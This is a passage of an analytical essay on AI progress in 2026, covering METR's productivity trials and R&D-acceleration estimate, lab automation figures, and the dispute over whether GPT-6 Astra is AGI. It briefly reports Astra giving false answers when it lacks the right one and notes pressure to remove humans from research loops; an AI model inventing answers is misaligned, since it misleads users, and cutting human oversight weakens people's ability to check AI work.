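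The result does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general. These developers knew their own projects unusually well, so an assistant could help them less than it could help a newcomer. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, and the models are long out of date.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) ran a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who returned from the original trial were about 18 per cent faster and the new recruits were about 4 per cent faster, but neither result clearly rules out zero effect.

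But by then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour made unaided jobs even less attractive. Some developers declined to join the study, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined said they had held back some jobs because they might have to do them without AI. For example, if a developer's jobs all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25 per cent. But if the developer submits only jobs that AI doesn't speed up, METR will measure no saving. METR concluded that AI probably helped more than in early 2025, but that it could not tell from its data how much and needed a different study design.

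The first trial found that practitioners overrated their tools, while the second probably understated the benefit because practitioners valued the tools so highly. Subtracting about 40 points from every later claim because of the 2025 result would be a mistake. But the trials do undermine the idea that using a tool daily makes someone a reliable judge of how much time it saves. A developer would need comparisons like METR's to judge that reliably, and hardly anyone makes them.

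### What the laboratories count

By November 2026 the AI companies were publishing several figures about their own use of AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collect them for Apollo Research:

- Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software.
- Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This means that it did most of a task from a general request while people supervised.
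- About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.
- OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

Google's leaders made similar claims without such figures. *2027*, a personal blog by The Random Archivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

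All these figures measure the amount of work done, which Pistillo and colleagues warn is an uncertain guide to research progress. If agents write ten times as much code as people would have bothered to write, their share goes above 90 per cent even if the research goes no faster. The share of work that Claude leads is more informative, but it depends on how Anthropic sorts and rates the tasks.

A simple formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, shows how a huge gain on some tasks can give a modest gain overall. If AI does a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

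1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When half the work is done twelve times as fast, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. This bottleneck explains why research has not sped up more, and it gives companies a strong reason to remove the person.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model also said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR called these answers very weak evidence, in part because people gave them with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the wording and its own research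 on how badly people answer such questions. The doubling may be more reliable than the figure of 12, because a bias that inflates every answer by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between two polls.

### A doubling at Anthropic

In its report of 5 November, METR tried to measure progress itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

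The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

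METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not a cause. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the factor of 1.7 that alarmed Kokotajlo and his colleagues.

METR gave several good reasons for doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Across all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. Either Anthropic looked weaker than it was in the earlier period, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their progress look steadier than it is.

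AI progress can also accelerate without a feedback loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented. Those models first appeared in 2024, so most of METR's comparison period includes them, and they can't easily explain a second acceleration after October 2025. But another invention might explain it, and METR thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the first part of that second acceleration.

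Outsiders can't check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much", in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

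It is hard to tell whether this finding helps Anthropic commercially. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving faster. But the finding also makes regulation more likely, and Anthropic's own August report had given a lower figure than METR's.

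That report mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that it looks to her as though Anthropic has crossed it.

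The measurement is too rough to show whether a company is at 1.9 or 2.1. The result also depends on whether one counts the whole acceleration, about 2, or only the part due to AI, about 1.7. The threshold works better as a warning that a company is near a doubling than as an exact cutoff.

A doubling also doesn't show whether an explosion will follow. A speed-up of 1.7 could come from a large first boost with a low k, in which case it will soon level off, or from a small boost with a k above 1. To tell which, someone would have to measure the speed-up repeatedly while tracking computing power and staff. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work.

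### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts rest on the wrong measurements. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks AI completes in the companies' everyday work. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the ones AI can complete are much shorter. From June to October 2026, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied.

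Naam and METR can both be right, because METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks and Naam's data concern poorly specified work. Poorly specified work matters more for the intelligence explosion, because step 3 of the scenario requires an AI that chooses good experiments, and nobody can grade that choice by running a test. McCandlish reads METR as saying that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models.

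Workplace data have a selection problem similar to the one in METR's second trial. People give an assistant harder jobs as it improves. If OpenAI's researchers keep handing over tasks at the edge of what the models can do, the success rate on real work may barely change while the models get much better. Naam also had to leave out Anthropic, the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration, because it had not released comparable data. Testing each new model at several companies on the same set of messy research tasks would give better evidence than the benchmarks or the usage logs.

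### Two forecasts with a deadline

In a conversation in November 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20 per cent. Erdil used to work at Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so his business would benefit if progress were faster than he expects. When he spoke to Patel in 2025, he thought AGI was about three decades away. One of his main reasons was that research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a million extra AI researchers would soon be held back by a shortage of computing power.

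Erdil's 20 per cent chance of an explosion within about two years is high for the sceptic in a debate. He and Kokotajlo would probably agree that a government should prepare for an explosion, though they might not agree about stopping AI development to avoid one. The result will also be weaker evidence about whose judgement is better than such a dramatic question suggests. If no explosion happens by the end of 2028, the result will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1, because he gave that outcome 80 per cent and Kokotajlo gave it less than 50. If one does happen, it will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1.

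Other observations could separate the accounts sooner, or on a different crux:

| Observation | Date | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose personal assistant works without special setting up | Narayanan said in 2025 that seeing one by the end of 2026 would greatly change his view | Methods are turning into applications faster than he expected |
| A leading company would rather lose its human AI researchers than its AIs | 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues | The chain in *AI 2027* has reached its third step |
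| AI completes software projects lasting several weeks alone, or does over half of AI research | None given | Forecasters with long timelines should revise them, according to Sarma and colleagues |
| AI still regularly fails at mundane tasks | End of 2029 | Capability has lagged behind the benchmarks, as both sides agreed it might |
| AI does half of knowledge jobs within three years of being able to do 90 per cent of them | Depends on when AGI arrives | Adoption is far faster than it was for electricity or computers |

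The second observation would be the most decisive, but outsiders may not see it. A company could keep its researchers for legal reasons, or out of loyalty, long after they stopped contributing. The simplest check would be to randomly assign researchers to two teams of equal skill, give one team the company's best AI and the other none, and compare what they discover in three months. But after METR's second trial, it may be hard to find anyone willing to join the team without AI.

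## The dispute over whether general AI arrived in 2026

Kokotajlo and Erdil both placed general AI in the future, but by the time of their argument several people in the industry had announced that it was already here. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived". He had already said so in March, according to Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026).

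If they are right, many of the forecasts described so far gave dates that were too late, and step 3 of the argument that there are no AI experts is false.

### Games without instructions

Brockman pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. The games come without instructions, so a player has to try things, guess what counts as winning, work out how the game behaves and then plan a way to the goal. In one game, certain spots on the screen turn out to be controls that rotate coloured parts or change their length.

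ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games. Players earn points for finishing and for using few actions, because the foundation wants to measure how much experience a player needs to understand a game.

The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it has and what it remembers. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between requests, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compresses long conversations so that they still fit in the model's memory. Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning the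 testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than without it at the highest. So keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra much more than being allowed to reason for longer.

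The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only half right. In July, the same two features tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Tripling Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness gives less than 25 per cent, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's 99.9 per cent. But The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.2 per cent on the Standard harness, cleared every level with one built by Nvidia, so good software around a model can greatly improve its results, at least on these games.

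Which score to use depends on the question. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 and mentioned the harness only in a footnote. That exaggerates how much the model improved, and the fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8. But the higher score seems fairer to me for judging whether an AI system can play these games as well as people. A chess player who forgot her thoughts after every move and had only a notepad would play badly too, and nobody tested the human players that way. ARC Prize, however, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

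Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rivals, while The Next Web points out that it uses documented features any developer can call. Both can be true, because any customer can switch the features on, but they work only with OpenAI's models.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency and called the result a major milestone, but it declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Mike Knoop, the other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

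### One person or every worker

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a test that Astra had passed. The paper compares Astra against a long list of proposed tests, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, and concludes that no test is generally accepted.

OpenAI's charter, Chollet, Google DeepMind and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, have each set a standard. One reason these give different verdicts is that they compare the machine with different people:

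| Standard | What AI has to do | Compared with | Has Astra met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Workers in all occupations | Nobody has shown it |
| Chollet | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Anyone learning something new | In the ARC-AGI-3 games, but not in general |
| Google DeepMind, level 2 | Match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | People trained in each task | In mathematics and much programming, but otherwise unclear |
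| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult | One person | They have scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, but not Astra |

OpenAI's GDPval test comes close to measuring general AI as the company's charter defines it. Professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, and EconoTimes (2026) still listed the result as missing in late October. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* finds the omission suspicious but concedes that a high score would not have proved much, because GDPval uses one-off tasks and a job lasts for months.

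There is some indirect evidence. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 80 points lower than its predecessor on a test weighted by economic value. The points are on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. On that scale the chance of winning a comparison against a rival rated d points higher is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

which for d = 80 is about 39 per cent. So a judge would usually have preferred the older model's work, even though Astra did better on long projects in the same company's tests. OpenAI's own results include 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 40.9 per cent on a set of data-science tasks. These are hard to interpret, because they show how much of a test Astra passed and not how a professional would have done on it.

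The charter's wording matters as much as the scores. Suppose that mental work makes up 60 per cent of the value of all work, and that AI outperforms people at three quarters of that mental work. That is 45 per cent of all work, less than half, so the system isn't AGI. If only mental work counts, the same system is well past the threshold. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that deciding what is economically valuable is a value judgement, because it depends on wages, laws and what a society rewards.

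Chollet's standard comes from a 2019 paper that separated skill from intelligence. A program can become brilliant at one game by playing it millions of times, so its skill reflects how much training it had. Intelligence, in his sense, is how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. Astra met this standard in games it had not seen before, which makes the result impressive. But Chollet's foundation asks that a system be able to learn any skill a human can, and the games cover only a small family of skills. Driving, which LeCun's teenager learns in twenty hours, is the obvious counterexample.

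Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023. Level 1, "emerging", means performing as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. They put ChatGPT there, so by their account a weak form of AGI has existed for several years. Level 2, "competent", is closer to what most people mean by AGI, and requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult. The later levels require it to beat 90 per cent, 99 per cent and finally all skilled adults. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so in translation the system is compared with translators. No human would reach level 2, because nobody is as good as the median translator, accountant, programmer and radiographer at once. A model can therefore know and do far more than any one person and still fall short of level 2.

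Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors avoid that problem by comparing AI with one well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, adapt the tests psychologists use for people, and count each ability equally. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

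A total like this depends on the weights. A model with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90 per cent, but an employee who forgot every Monday what she had learned the week before would be much less useful than her colleagues. People can also disagree about how much credit to give substitutes for memory. In OpenAI's programming tool, Astra keeps notes and can search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of compensation a contortion and would presumably give it little credit, while someone who cares only whether the work gets done would give it more.

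The surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is stricter than any of these because it covers every task, and nobody has claimed that Astra meets it.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, including the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. They note that people count as generally intelligent although no one can do everything. They argue that a machine should therefore need only enough breadth and depth, and should not have to be perfect, master every field, think as humans do or surpass the best of them.

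Chen and his colleagues think language models have both. In a 2025 experiment, judges talked for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, and took GPT-4.5 for the person 73 per cent of the time. Models had also reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, helped to prove theorems and passed examinations in many subjects. Chen and his colleagues argue that if a stranger could do all that, nobody would ask for more evidence of the stranger's intelligence. They answer the objection that models have no bodies by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthetic speech.

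This argument is strong against people who demand that AI succeed at everything, but its comparison with a stranger is weak. We can infer a lot about people from examinations because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who qualifies as a lawyer can almost certainly keep a diary and notice that she has made the same mistake twice. A model's abilities don't occur together in the same way, so the same examination result supports fewer conclusions about what else it can do.

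IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* uses the horse Clever Hans to show that passing a test can be misleading. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was responding to people's unconscious signals. Failing can also be misleading, when someone does badly only because the test procedure is unfamiliar. Sol's 7.8 per cent was probably in part a failure of this kind, since the score rose so much once the model could keep its reasoning.

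### Marcus on Astra

Gary Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he called Astra a genuine advance. During the games, Astra wrote itself a compact code for the objects, the rules and the moves it planned. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world like this, and he felt vindicated.

He still denies that Astra is AGI, mainly because nobody knows how robust this ability is outside the games. He expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. He also complains that OpenAI let enthusiasts but not sceptics try the model before its release.

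The evidence so far fits his expectation reasonably well. Artificial Analysis found that when Astra doesn't know the right answer, it gives a false one 51 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways. In *AI #196*, he called AI remarkably bad at writing, the same week he was celebrating its mathematics.

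But some of this evidence is about usefulness, and an intelligent person can be a poor employee. Marcus's position has also become harder to test. In December 2025 he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). If a system built around a language model now makes symbolic models of its surroundings, it has some of what he thought was missing. He can reasonably ask how reliable it is, but testing his position would require a number for how reliable is enough.

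Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, set an even harder standard. He told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but optical illusions fool intelligent adults too, so a few odd failures don't show that a mind lacks general intelligence. The number of failures matters, and so does whether they interfere with ordinary tasks.

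### Moving the goalposts and lowering the bar

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition to suit itself. The consultancy Forrester accuses the sceptics of this in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, but he answered Huang's announcement with ten tasks from a bet he had made. Forrester says that he shifted the debate and that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence.

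The first complaint is wrong about the order of events. Marcus published the ten tasks at the end of 2024, and the definition appeared in October 2025, so he didn't invent harder tasks because Astra had done well. The second complaint is partly fair, because he had two standards to choose from and used the harder one. But the easier one wouldn't have settled the matter in September, because Astra had no score on it.

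Chollet's foundation has replaced its test twice as AI improved, which can make it look guiltier. Its defence is that it never promised that any one test would settle the question. Chollet has long said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each new version of the test is an attempt to find such tasks, which gets harder as AI improves. The drawback of this standard is that one new task can show that AGI hasn't arrived, but the foundation can show that it has only by failing to find any more.

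Standards can also change for good reasons. People once took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, but Deep Blue played superb chess and could do nothing else, so it made sense to drop chess as the test. Anyone who drops a test after AI passes it ought to give a similar explanation of why passing meant less than people thought.

Tech Trenches makes this charge against OpenAI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied the term to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. In August 2025 Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", and he has since called it an "irrelevant marketing term", while adding that it was "sort of" here, or close. At the Astra briefing Brockman described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which provides no test that a system could fail.

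OpenAI once had a direct financial reason to say it had reached AGI, because under its old contract with Microsoft, some of its payments would have ended once it was judged to have done so. An amended contract of April 2026 removed that condition. Brockman made his claim after the change, which counts a little against the idea that he made it for the money. But Walsh notes that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive too. Huang plainly does, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

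The fairest test of these accusations is whether each party kept to what it wrote before the result came in. ARC Prize had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it kept to that. Marcus kept to tasks he had already published. OpenAI's president announced the AGI era without showing that Astra meets the definition in the company's charter, which OpenAI never withdrew. On this evidence, the accusation against OpenAI is better founded than the one against the sceptics. The sceptics could still be wrong about Astra, because OpenAI's claim may be true even though the company didn't show that it is.

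### After Astra

In the Cybernews poll that October, 23 of 103 researchers (22.3 per cent) said that AGI already exists. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the field, the true share could easily be anything from 15 to 31 per cent, and people with strong views may have been more willing to answer. Two researchers could also agree about everything Astra can do and still give opposite answers if one thinks of AGI as DeepMind's level 1 and the other thinks of it as HLMI. The poll does show that the claim has supporters outside the companies that profit from it, and that most of the researchers who replied did not support it.

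The claims became bolder in November, after an Anthropic researcher and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he didn't name the model, and that LeCun replied that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped devise its levels of AGI, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, so he evidently does not think it has already arrived.

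Results in mathematics are strong evidence of depth in one field but much weaker evidence of breadth. They also come from different systems, whereas a general intelligence is supposed to have its abilities in one. OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, so AGI Society warns against counting that proof among Astra's achievements. People also still do part of the work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) declares that AI has crossed a threshold, but says that human researchers choose the problems, supply the first strategies and have to interpret the results. A system that needs this help may still be as intelligent as a good research assistant, but it falls short of the "highly autonomous" systems in OpenAI's charter.

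### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
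- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help
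- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. Write p for the chance that AI does at least eight of the tasks. The stakes are fair when

p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000

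which makes p equal to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Brundage must have been at least that confident for the terms to look good to him, whereas Marcus needed only a 9 per cent chance of winning. Accepting the bet therefore says much more about Brundage's beliefs than about Marcus's. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance. If they were right, he could expect to be about $16,000 worse off.

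Brundage wins the bet only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of the ten call for prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries, so he needs at least one achievement that hardly any human could match. This supports Forrester's complaint about superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage are open about this, and say that the criteria come from two essays by Marcus, about AGI and about intelligence on a par with leading humans. The bet is a poor test of whether AI matches an ordinary educated adult, who would also struggle with the legal briefs, the code and the proofs.

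Marcus, one of the two parties to the bet, wrote on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. The judges have until the deadline to decide. The task about proofs looks closest to being done. OpenAI's translation of its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean is a step towards it, but OpenAI's own system produced that proof, and the task covers any proof in the literature. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the task about video games, though commercial games are far larger and messier. The Riemann proof might qualify as a discovery of Nobel quality if the judges accept mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, but a human mathematician worked on it with Claude.

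The bet fixes the list of tasks, the stakes and the date in advance, which is more than Brockman or Huang did. Judges can count lines of code, but they will have to decide for themselves what makes a biography engaging or a book worthy of a Pulitzer. The terms also refer to "AI systems" in the plural and don't clearly require one system to do all eight tasks. If a mathematics model did one task and a film model another, Brundage might win without anyone having built a general intelligence.
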